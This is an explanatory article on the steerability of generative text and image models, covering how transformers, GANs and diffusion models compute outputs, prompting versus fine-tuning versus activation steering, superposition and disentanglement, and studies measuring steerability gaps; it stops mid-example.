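# Steerability of generative models: controlling outputs through human-understandable variables

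## What is a generative model, and where can a person act on it?

A generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, is a computer model that produces new text, images or other data resembling the data it was trained on. Steerability is the degree to which a person can get the output they want from such a model without unwanted changes. For example, a user of a steerable model can make a chatbot's reply more formal while keeping its content, or add a smile to a generated portrait without otherwise changing the face. Most people steer by typing a request. Researchers in one programme argue that good steering also requires variables inside the model that people can name, read and set. Judging that view requires a rough understanding of what a model computes between the request and the output, and which parts of that computation a person can act on.

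*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) distinguishes generative models from discriminative ones. A discriminative model maps an input to a label, for instance a photograph to the word "cat". A generative model approximates the probability distribution behind the data, so that a random sample from the model looks like another item from the same source. Both kinds are now usually neural networks, which compute their outputs through many simple arithmetic operations that use a large set of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to make the output fit the training data a little better, and they stay fixed after training.

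### From text to a probability for each next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the probability of a whole text as the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. For every token it writes, the model therefore only has to assign a probability to each entry in the vocabulary, given the text so far.

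The usual design for this job is the transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017. It first looks up a list of numbers, the embedding, for each token in the text. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Each step adds its result to the list it received. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state, or activation. The token "bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank", but its hidden states differ because attention has mixed in information from the word before it.

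*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. If we count one hidden state per layer, that is about 131,000 numbers per token, or about 13 million for a text of a hundred tokens. The model recomputes these numbers for each text, while its weights stay the same.

The last step turns a hidden state into probabilities. In a left-to-right model only the last position can draw on the entire text, so the hidden state that counts is the one at the last position after the final layer. Call it *h*. For every token *y* in the vocabulary the model also holds an output row *W*(*y*), a list of weights exactly as long as *h*. The score of the token, its logit, is the product of the two:

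ℓ(*y*) = *h* · *W*(*y*)

The dot means that one multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define the logit in the same way. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

*p*(*y*) = exp(ℓ(*y*)) / Σ exp(ℓ(*v*))

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1.

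As a toy example, suppose a model has hidden states of only two numbers and a vocabulary of only three tokens, and is about to begin a reply to a letter. Let *h* be (1, 2), and let the output rows be (0, 1) for "Hi", (1, 0) for "Dear" and (0, 0) for "The". The logits are then 2, 1 and 0, and softmax gives "Hi" 67%, "Dear" 24% and "The" 9%. The program draws one token at random according to these percentages, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different replies.

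Language models usually write from left to right, but they do not have to, as Dieleman (2026) points out at the start of *Continuous diffusion language models*, a survey of the alternatives. One alternative, the masked diffusion language model, fills in blanks. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained such a model with 8 billion weights. During training, they replaced a random share of the tokens in each text, from almost none to all, with a mask symbol, and the model learned to restore the originals. To write a reply, the model starts from a row of masks and predicts every hidden token at once. It then masks some of its predictions again, for instance those with the lowest probability, and repeats the process until no masks remain. Each position can draw on the text to its right as well as to its left. As in a left-to-right model, the predictions come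 from logits, but the model computes them at every masked position instead of only at the end of the text.

Diffusion language models have since grown well beyond that size, to 100 billion weights in *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025). *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a model that refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and generates roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single graphics processor. The design matters for steerability because Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built around human-understandable concepts, is also a diffusion language model.

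### How image models work, and what a latent vector is

A computer represents an image as an array of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel (Lu, *Generative Models*, 2026). A picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 numbers. Nearly all possible arrays of that size look like static, and an image model has to produce the rare ones that look like pictures. The three families of models below all start with random numbers and use latent variables to turn them into an image. Kingma and Welling define latent variables as variables that are part of the model but are not observed, and are therefore not in the dataset. A latent vector is a list of these variables, from which the model makes one particular image.

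*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks train against each other. The paper compares them to counterfeiters and police. The generator turns a latent vector of random numbers into an image in one pass. The discriminator receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's weights to better distinguish real images from generated ones and adjusting the generator's weights to produce images that the discriminator scores as real. After training, the generator produces images without the discriminator. The paper also shows images generated at points along a straight line between two latent vectors, in which a handwritten 1 turns into a 5. The position of the latent vector is therefore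 related to what the image shows.

A variational autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps an image to a small region of latent vectors, described by an average and a spread, and the decoder maps a latent vector back to an image. Training balances the goal of making the decoded image match the original against the goal of keeping the latent vectors close to a simple bell-shaped distribution. The second goal makes the model generative, because one can then draw a new latent vector from that distribution and decode it into an image that was not in the training set. Unlike a GAN, the model can also use its encoder to get latent vectors for existing images.

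Diffusion models, which Lu describes as the driving force behind today's leading systems, make an image gradually. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) added a little random noise to each training image at each of 1,000 steps, until nothing of the picture remained. They trained a network to predict the noise in a noisy image. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of the 1,000 steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the diffusion model as a relative of the variational autoencoder in which the encoder adds noise by a fixed procedure and only the decoder, which removes the noise, needs training. The latent variables are the noisy images, so each is as large as the picture.

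Running diffusion on images of that size takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues therefore first compressed images with an autoencoder and ran the diffusion on the compressed version. With compression by a factor of 8 in each direction, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid, and the decoder restores the full image in one pass at the end. They also let text guide the image. A separate network turns the written prompt into vectors, and attention steps inside the diffusion network mix these into its hidden states at each round of noise removal. Image models thus have hidden states too, in addition to their latent vectors.

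### Three places to act

To get a different output from a finished model, a person can change its input, its weights, or the numbers it computes along the way. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing methods along these lines. Suppose the toy model was about to open a reply with "Hi", and the request is "make this reply more formal".

Prompting changes the input. The person types the request after the draft, and its words become additional tokens. At all later positions, the attention steps take in information from those tokens, which changes the hidden states. In the toy case, *h* might change from (1, 2) to (3, 2), which would raise the probability of "Dear" from 24% to 71%. The weights stay the same, and the person affects *h* only through the words of the request.

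Fine-tuning changes the weights by resuming training on chosen examples, such as requests paired with formal replies. This raises the probability of the tokens in those replies. Suppose that in the toy model it changed the output row for "Dear" from (1, 0) to (3, 0). With *h* still at (1, 2), the logit of "Dear" is then 3, and its probability is again 71%. Real fine-tuning usually alters weights throughout the layers, though variants that need less computation freeze most of them and train a small number. The fine-tuned model tends to reply formally without being asked, until someone restores the old weights or trains it further.

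An intervention changes the hidden states. Software sets or shifts some of their numbers while the model runs, and the prompt and the weights stay the same. In the toy model, adding 2 × *v* to *h*, with *v* = (1, 0), gives (3, 2). Each token's logit is the dot product of *h* and an output row, so it grows by exactly 2 × *v* · *W*(*y*), which is 2 for "Dear" and 0 for "Hi" and "The". The probability of "Dear" is again 71%. In practice, the software often adds the vector at an earlier layer. The layers above then work on the altered state, so one can no longer calculate the change in the logits with a single multiplication. When the software stops adding the vector, the model computes as it did before. Ostermann and colleagues report that researchers have steered formality, among other attributes, in this way.

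The example is designed so that all three methods give the same probabilities for one token. On a different text the probabilities would generally differ, because a new output row, a new prompt and a fixed shift of *h* each combine differently with what the text contributes.

A person can act on an image model in the same places. They can rewrite the prompt, fine-tune the network on portraits of smiling people, or shift a variable inside it. Ostermann and colleagues trace shifting an internal variable back to GANs and variational autoencoders, where researchers changed the facial expression in a picture by moving a latent vector along a particular direction, without retraining.

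### What a control variable is

A person can intervene on a model without knowing what the intervention will do. For example, anyone with access to the model can add 2 to the 1,307th number of a hidden state, and the output may change, but nobody could predict how. A control variable is a variable inside the model that a person can identify by a meaningful name, read and set, with a corresponding change in the output.

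Setting a human-understandable variable differs from writing a prompt in the way that turning an oven's temperature dial differs from sending the cook a note. Someone using the dial can see that it is set to 180 degrees and turn it to 200. If they instead send a note asking for the oven to be "a bit hotter", the cook decides how many degrees that means. A person can also use a note to ask for things that have no dial, such as a crust like last Sunday's. A dial may also have the wrong label, or may turn on the fan along with the heat.

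In the running example, a control variable for formality would show how formal the model's present state is, and a person could raise it by a chosen amount. A person who writes "Make this reply more formal" is instead giving the model an instruction. Ostermann and colleagues describe prompting as indirect control, which works through instructions and demonstrations.

Ordinary training does not label the millions of numbers that a language model computes for a reply. To control a concept such as formal tone, researchers can search a trained model for a steering vector, a direction in the space of hidden states that corresponds to the concept. Or they can train the model from the start with a concept bottleneck, a layer whose parts represent named concepts and from which the model computes its output.

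## Why are generative models called inscrutable and hard to steer?

Ordinary training does not label the numbers inside a generative model, and some researchers think this is why people struggle to control the output. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) describes generative models as "opaque and difficult to steer reliably". *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) calls language models "inscrutable black boxes".

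Ismail and Adebayo co-founded Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis. The diagnosis also combines two problems that can occur separately. "Inscrutable" means that people cannot read what the model computes, and "hard to steer" means that they cannot get the output they want. The argument therefore needs reasons to think that hidden states are unreadable, and then a reason why that should make steering hard.

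### Training rewards prediction or realism

For a language model that writes from left to right, training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th token in a training text, and the sum runs over all *N* tokens. The loss is small if the model gave a high probability to each token that came next. Nothing in the formula refers to the hidden states. The training objectives for image models don't refer to them either. A GAN's generator is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator scores as real, and a diffusion model is trained to predict noise accurately. Madsen and colleagues regard this as the root of the problem, since the objective does not require hidden states to split into meaningful units.

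The letter-opening toy model shows how much freedom this leaves. Its hidden state was (1, 2) and its output rows were (0, 1) for "Hi", (1, 0) for "Dear" and (0, 0) for "The", which gave the logits 2, 1 and 0. The first number affects only "Dear" and the second only "Hi", so a person could use either number to adjust one greeting's logit. We can replace every hidden state (*a*, *b*) with (*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*), and change the output rows to (½, −½) for "Hi" and (½, ½) for "Dear". The hidden state becomes (3, −1), and the logits are still 2, 1 and 0. Both versions give the same probabilities for every text, so they have the same loss. But in the new version, raising the first number by 1 raises the logits of both greetings by ½.

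Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that any invertible matrix can scramble a representation in this way, provided that the next weights undo the scrambling. Some layers leave less freedom because they apply a function to each number separately, which can encourage individual numbers to line up with single concepts.

A model may develop some readable parts even if its training loss does not reward them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes how researchers inspected older text networks one neuron (a single number in a layer) at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, although nobody had trained them to.

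There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that concepts such as topic or sentiment generate both a text *x* and its next token. They prove that the final hidden state *h*(*x*) of a well-trained model then approximately satisfies

*h*(*x*) ≈ *A* · log *p*(*c* | *x*) + *b*

The term log *p*(*c* | *x*) is a list of the log probabilities, given the text, of every possible combination of concept values. *A* is a fixed table of weights, and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. The result holds under several conditions, including that the text nearly determines the concepts behind it. Experiments on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models were consistent with the theorem.

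If the theorem describes real models, next-token prediction alone makes the hidden states encode concepts in a fairly simple form. Madsen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that there is no reason for a standard model's representations to be interpretable. But *A* can mix the concepts together, as the scrambling did in the toy model, and training does not identify *A*.

### More concepts than dimensions

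A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. Madsen and colleagues compiled a library of over 33,000 named concepts for Steerling-8B alone. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks. They trained one to store five features (properties of the input, named or not) in two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones, in two directions at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

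The drawback is interference, which can be calculated for a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, readings along the directions of its two absent neighbours are 0.31. Readings along the other two directions are −0.81, and the network removes these by setting negative values to zero. If both neighbours of an absent feature are present, its reading rises to 0.62, making it harder to distinguish from a feature that is present. The scheme therefore works well only when few features occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the theory, reports that a single linear map can read back every combination of present features only if the number of dimensions grows almost with the square of the number of features present.

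Researchers have not settled whether large language models use superposition. The main evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite each hidden state as a few active features out of many. Researchers used one to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats this as direct evidence of superposition. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis. They note that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and that neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models to real networks.

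It is easier to show that the directions a model uses for different concepts overlap than to explain why. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. For each scale, they computed a direction in the hidden states of two Llama models from the differences between ten pairs of opposite words. They then added one direction to the hidden states of a word and asked the model to rate that word on the other scales. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful", for instance, also makes the model more likely to call it soft. These side effects were larger when the directions overlapped more. In the larger model, with 70 billion weights, the side effects were much weaker, but so was the effect on the intended scale.

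This overlap may reflect how people use the words rather than a shortage of dimensions in the model. Kozlowski and Boutyline compared the directions with a survey of 1,750 people and found that the scales that overlap in the model are largely those that people associate with each other. A model with more dimensions might therefore keep the overlap. Overlapping directions make hidden states hard to read, and they also mean that adjusting a correctly labelled internal dial has side effects, which is a problem for the programme that recommends such dials.

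### Independent factors without labels

One could try to make a model's latent variables readable by training the model to keep them independent of each other. Researchers call a representation disentangled if a change in one underlying factor of the data, such as a smile or the lighting in a portrait, changes only one variable. Many tried to achieve this without labels, mostly with variational autoencoders. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can guarantee disentanglement from the data alone.

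The reasoning is easiest to follow with two factors. Suppose that *s* sets the smile in a portrait and *t* the brightness, and that a model draws both independently from the same bell curve around zero. Define two new variables:

*u* = (*s* + *t*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *t*)/√2

Many draws of *s* and *t*, plotted as points, form a round cloud. Switching to *u* and *v* turns and flips the cloud without changing its shape, so *u* and *v* are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second model can draw *u* and *v*, recover *s* and *t* from them and produce the same portraits with the same frequencies as the first. But turning up *u* both broadens the smile and brightens the picture. The two models can't be distinguished from their portraits alone, so any variables that a training method learns only from portraits are entangled with respect to at least one of the models.

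The theorem extends this to two or more independent variables and to distributions other than the bell curve. There are always infinitely many ways to recode the variables so that every new one depends on every old one while the data look the same. Liu and colleagues' proof for language models is more favourable but leaves a similar gap, because it recovers concepts only up to the unknown mixture *A*.

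Locatello and colleagues stress that the theorem does not rule out success in practice, because a method with suitable built-in assumptions might exploit the structure in real data. They therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images, and scored how disentangled the results were. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. The method and its main setting together explained 59%, and the random numbers used in training accounted for the rest. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the models that scored well without using labels.

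These were small models of toy images, and the theorem concerns learning without labels. Language models and text-to-image models fit that description less well, because words in their training data name many of the factors people care about. But ordinary training does not tie those words to particular variables. The result is best read as a reason to use labels, though it does not show how many a large model would need.

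### Equally good models can differ inside

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The second had the same architecture but started from random weights, and the researchers trained it in the conventional way to copy the first network's picture, which it did almost perfectly.

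The two networks' outputs were indistinguishable, but their internal structures had little in common. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the conventionally trained network, the symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the other network it only distorted the picture, so only the Picbreeder network had usable controls. However, each network draws only one picture, and the two came about in very different ways, so the comparison does not show how large the difference is in a language model.

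*Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows the same freedom in a simple two-layer network. The network's weights can drift continuously, changing the hidden layer while the output stays the same. These solutions differ in how sensitive they are to noise and how easily a linear method can decode them.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact answer for models that turn a hidden state into probabilities with logits and softmax. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities, and their hidden states and output rows vary enough, their hidden states match up to a linear transformation. This guarantee fails if the probabilities are only nearly the same, because the researchers could construct pairs of models whose probabilities are arbitrarily close but whose hidden states are not related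 by any linear transformation. They also found large internal differences between image classifiers of similar accuracy, though in tests on synthetic data, wider networks were more alike internally.

This matters for anyone who explains a model by its parts. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports that, on one data set, two predictive models with nearly identical accuracy could disagree about the importance of the same input variable, with one ranking it first of 20 and the other eleventh. Madsen and colleagues conclude that even a correct explanation describes one arbitrary model among many that training could have produced. It is unclear how much large language models differ from one another. According to Barez and colleagues, there is good evidence that similar computational patterns recur across models, but weaker evidence that their hidden states converge.

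This is less of a problem for steering than for explanation. A person who wants a more formal reply needs a dial that works in the model they are using, even if another training run would have put it elsewhere. But someone may have to find and check the dial again in the next version of the model.

### From unreadable to hard to steer

*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024), the full version of a 2023 workshop paper, links the two complaints with an example from protein design. An expert wants to know whether a model that generates protein sequences has captured toxicity and thermostability, which is how well a protein withstands heat. The expert would ideally also control both properties by asking for sequences within a chosen range of each. This example is only motivation, as the paper's experiments used images, including faces, birds and digits. Researchers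 have since extended the approach to protein models.

Without controls they understand, experts have to vary the input, generate new sequences, test them and discard the failures. Maneesh Agrawala, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2023 essay that unpredictable black boxes make terrible interfaces because users cannot predict how changing the input will affect the output. Changing "formal" to "professional" in a prompt alters the hidden states at every later position, and no user can work out the effect in advance. Ismail and colleagues describe prompting in a 2025 post as nudging the model and hoping that it responds, but they do not report any tests with users. User studies by Vafa and colleagues and tests by Chang and colleagues have measured how far results fall short of requests.

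This unpredictability is a bigger problem when the result is harder to check. A person who wants a formal letter can read the reply, rephrase the request and try again within a minute. Checking a protein may require a laboratory experiment, so each failed attempt takes time and money.

Developers have a related difficulty when they want to repair a model. Suppose the protein model keeps producing toxic sequences. It may have no variable for toxicity, or it may have one that hardly affects the output. The variable may also be linked to thermostability, so that making a protein more heat-resistant also makes it more toxic. These faults need different repairs, and the developer may not be able to tell from the sequences alone which one is present. Fine-tuning on harmless sequences might reduce the toxicity in each case, but the developer would not know what else had changed. Kumar and colleagues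 give a hypothetical example from images, in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the background foliage.

### Opaque models that follow instructions

None of this shows that an unreadable model must be hard to steer. Kumar and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the form of a language model's hidden states may not matter if the model answers questions well. Developers can fine-tune a model on instructions and good responses to them, which rewards output that matches the request. Like next-token prediction, this training does not require readable variables.

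The objection has become stronger as models have improved. The leading models of 2026 carry out long tasks, including programming projects, from written instructions. Adebayo (2026), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, argues for readable models but lists gold-medal performances at the International Mathematical Olympiad among the achievements of today's opaque ones. An Olympiad solution that ignores one condition is usually wrong, so these results also show that a model can follow detailed written requirements. People can therefore already steer opaque models well towards many goals.

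It is also unclear whether looking inside a model helps people predict what it will do. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which AI agents had to predict how a model would have behaved in different circumstances. Tools for reading the model's hidden states gave the agents no advantage over transcripts of its behaviour. This counts against the assumption that users fail to predict a prompt's effect because they cannot see the hidden states.

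One remaining argument for internal variables is that they allow finer adjustments than written requests. "Slightly more formal" does not specify an amount, and "formality 7 out of 10" has a definite meaning only if training has given the model a consistent scale. A person can increase an internal variable in steps as small as they like, but they still have to check whether equal steps change the output by equal amounts.

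Models may also fail when asked for rare combinations of properties. A model may have seen many heat-resistant proteins and many harmless ones, but few that have both properties and bind to a particular target. In the pentagon, interference grew when several features were present at once. Kumar and colleagues expect disorganised representations to do the most damage where training examples are scarce. Both arguments extrapolate from very small networks, so they give a reason to test such combinations but do not show that large models fail at them or that internal dials would do better.

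The case for calling generative models inscrutable is strongest when control has failed and someone needs to know why. Instruction-following tests measure whether the output met the request. If it did not, a new prompt may fix the problem without revealing whether the old wording was unclear, the model lacked the concept or two concepts were entangled. Accurate outputs can also hide faults in the model. Adebayo cites a transformer trained on Manhattan taxi rides that gave directions with near-perfect accuracy, although its implied map of the city contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist.

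## What should it mean for a generative model to be steerable?

Whether opaque models are hard to steer depends partly on what counts as steering. A chatbot asked to make a letter more formal may return one that is far too formal, or one that has the right tone but drops a paragraph. A test that checks only whether formality increased would count both as successes. Researchers have proposed several definitions of steerability, which differ in the kind of control they consider and in the errors they count.

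### How far a picture can move

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, took the word from image processing and asked how far one can move a GAN's picture by changing its latent vector. For each transformation, such as zooming in, they searched for a direction *w* in latent space such that

*G*(*z* + α*w*) ≈ edit(*G*(*z*), α)

Here *G*(*z*) is the picture that the generator makes from the latent vector *z*, and α sets the amount of change. The right-hand side is an ordinary edit of that picture, such as an enlarged crop. Software can make as many of these edits as the search requires, so no one has to label pictures.

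The main experiments used BigGAN, a model trained on photographs of 1,000 categories of object. The directions worked only up to a point. The zoom towards a dog stopped once its face filled the frame, and no step size rotated a pizza. The direction that turned red sports cars blue could not recolour fire engines, presumably because almost every fire engine in the training photographs is red.

To test this explanation, Jahanian and colleagues measured how much an attribute varied among the training photographs of a category and how far they could move it in generated ones. The two were positively correlated for all four attributes, with coefficients from 0.28 for horizontal position to 0.59 for brightness. For example, laptops appear at many sizes in the photographs but robins do not, and the zoom had a wider range for laptops. Based on the squared coefficients, variety in the training data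 accounts for 8% to 35% of the differences between categories in how far an attribute could be moved. The data therefore limit steering, though they are probably not the only limit. In a small model of handwritten digits, the researchers widened the range by adding edited copies of the digits to the training data.

*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) found that a small number of training examples can be enough to make it possible to steer a diffusion model to produce a concept. When poor training data made prompts fail, interventions often still produced the concept.

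Jahanian and colleagues chose the transformations in their experiments, and nobody was trying to get a particular picture. A model could do well on this measure and still frustrate the people who use it.

### What a model can make and what a user can get

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, start from a user with a goal. Let *A* be the score that the best conceivable output would get from this user, *B* the score of the best output that the model can produce, and *C* the score of the output the user ends up with. The user's shortfall then splits into two parts:

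*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*)

*A* − *B* is the producibility gap, and *B* − *C* is the steerability gap. Suppose an illustrator wants a watercolour of a certain harbour at dusk. A perfect picture scores 10 points, the best one the model can make scores 8, and the one the illustrator has after an afternoon of prompting scores 5. The producibility gap is 2 and the steerability gap is 3. More training data might reduce the producibility gap, but the illustrator needs a better way to get the model to produce a picture it can already make in order to reduce the steerability gap.

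A model that always returns the same picture of a cat is perfectly steerable. Every user gets the best picture it can make, so *B* equals *C* and the steerability gap is zero for every goal. The model is still useless to almost everyone, and the producibility gap accounts for the whole shortfall.

Vafa and colleagues demonstrated a milder version of this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. They restricted the model to fewer and fewer random seeds, the numbers that determine the noise from which a picture starts. With fewer seeds, participants came closer to their goal, but the model became worse at matching pictures from other models. A steerability score therefore means little without a measure of what the model can produce.

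Measuring *B* − *C* is difficult because researchers rarely know exactly what a user wants and cannot search through everything a model can make. Vafa and colleagues avoided both problems by using the model's own output as the goal. They had the model generate a picture from a dataset caption, then showed the picture without the caption to a participant. The participant had five attempts to reproduce it by prompting the same model, and saw each result before writing the next prompt. Since the model had made the goal picture, a perfect match was possible, so any remaining distance counted as part of the steerability gap.

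The study covered ten text-to-image models, including DALL-E 2 and 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion and two of Flux. Its 277 participants made 2,770 attempts at 554 goal images. Other people rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27% and "very satisfied" with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no progress. This rate ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Photon-flash.

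Raters also judged that 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts fitted the goal picture better than the pictures the model made from them. Poor descriptions therefore do not fully explain these results, since the model sometimes strayed from what participants described.

Vafa and colleagues also checked whether participants learned anything from their attempts. According to an automatic similarity score, a participant's best picture was on average 23% more similar to the goal than their first. But the best of five tries will usually beat the first, even if the participant changes the prompt at random. So the researchers had a language model rewrite each participant's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the pictures. With as many tries as the participants had, the best of these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement, so about half of the apparent learning could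 have been luck. With 20 rewrites, the best achieved 87%.

The task is stricter than most real uses. Someone who needs clip art for a presentation would accept many different pictures, so their steerability gap would probably be smaller than that of someone copying one picture exactly. On the other hand, participants could see their goal, while real users often have only a vague idea of theirs. Participants also did not know the random seed behind the goal picture, but there was no significant difference when people could choose seeds in a further experiment.

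A smaller study with five language models had similar results. The model rewrote a news headline in a distinctive style, and participants then had to get it to produce that version again, using prompts that contained none of the words the model had added. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt was not reliably closer to the target headline than the first. This is weaker evidence about everyday writing, where a user who wants a particular phrase can type it.

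### Choosing instead of describing

If words are a poor way to specify a picture, people might do better by choosing among pictures. Vafa and colleagues tested this with 500 participants and Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model that anyone can download and alter. Some participants steered by prompting. Others wrote one prompt and then repeatedly chose among the current picture and two variations of it. The software made the variations by adding random numbers to the noise vector and the prompt's embedding.

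In one version of the method, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward, to decide how large the variations should be. For instance, the software could make larger changes early on and smaller ones after a participant had rejected a suggestion. The training used simulated users instead of people. The table shows the average rise in similarity to the goal between the first and last picture, and how often the last picture was closer to the goal than the first.

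| Way of steering | Pictures from general captions | Abstract tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.025 (closer in 55%) | 0.029 (closer in 56%) |
| Choosing variations | 0.040 (closer in 62%) | 0.053 (closer in 67%) |
| Choosing variations of learned size | 0.053 (closer in 74%) | 0.072 (closer in 71%) |

Choosing variations of learned size produced more than twice as much improvement as prompting, and 1.6 to 1.8 times as much without the learned sizes. The advantage was largest for the tile patterns, which are hard to describe.

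This result only partly supports the case for internal controls. The participants steered the model by changing numbers inside it, and this worked better than prompting. But those numbers had no names, and nobody read or set them deliberately. The participants only had to recognise a better picture. The experiment therefore supports giving users more than a text box, but it doesn't show that they need variables they can understand.

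### Newer image models

The ten image models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the copying task with current ones. The closest evidence is from *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), which tested more than 20 recent models on 801 very hard prompts. Each prompt has requirements that software can check, such as 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, and a picture passes only if it meets all of them. The best dedicated image model, Nano Banana Pro, passed 23.9% of the prompts the software could score, and GPT-Image-2.5 passed 14.9%.

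Such a failure could come from either gap, since the model may be unable to make the picture or the prompt may fail to elicit it. One experiment helps tell them apart. Hu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts without changing their requirements, then gave the new versions to the same image model, GPT-Image-2.5. Its score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, so it could already make many of the pictures it had failed to produce. In Vafa and colleagues' terms, a good part of the shortfall was a steerability gap.

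But the rewriter may have contributed more than clearer wording. On prompts that require working something out, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. A language model can decide which faces the 23 dice should show and list them, so the image model only has to draw them. On spatial and three-dimensional tasks, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 with the rewritten prompts. A weaker rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference overall.

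Automatic rewriting can also hinder the user. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) had people try to reproduce target pictures and found that rewriting their prompts with GPT-4 substantially eroded the gains from using DALL-E 3. This result probably differs from that of *GenOlympiad* because the prompts there state everything that counts, while a person describing a picture leaves things out, and a rewriter that has not seen the picture can only guess at them.

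### Errors of amount and errors of direction

A rating of similarity shows that an output missed its goal, but not how. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separate two kinds of error. They describe each text as a point in a goal-space, whose axes are measurable attributes on a scale from 0 to 1. A request to rewrite a text then has a starting point *s*, a goal *g* and an output *o*. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the output:

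error = ‖*g* − *o*‖

The double bars stand for the length of an arrow. The arrow from *o* to *g* has one part that runs along the requested direction, from *s* to *g*, and another at right angles to it. If *a* and *b* are the lengths of these two parts, then

miscalibration = *a* / ‖*g* − *s*‖

orthogonality = *b* / ‖*o* − *s*‖

Miscalibration measures how far the output overshoots or undershoots the requested change, as a proportion of that request. Orthogonality measures side effects as a proportion of the change that actually took place. Both are zero for a perfect output.

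Take two axes, reading difficulty and length, and a text at (0.2, 0.5). The user wants it to be harder to read and equally long, so the goal is (0.6, 0.5). The model returns a text at (0.5, 0.8), which is harder to read but also much longer.

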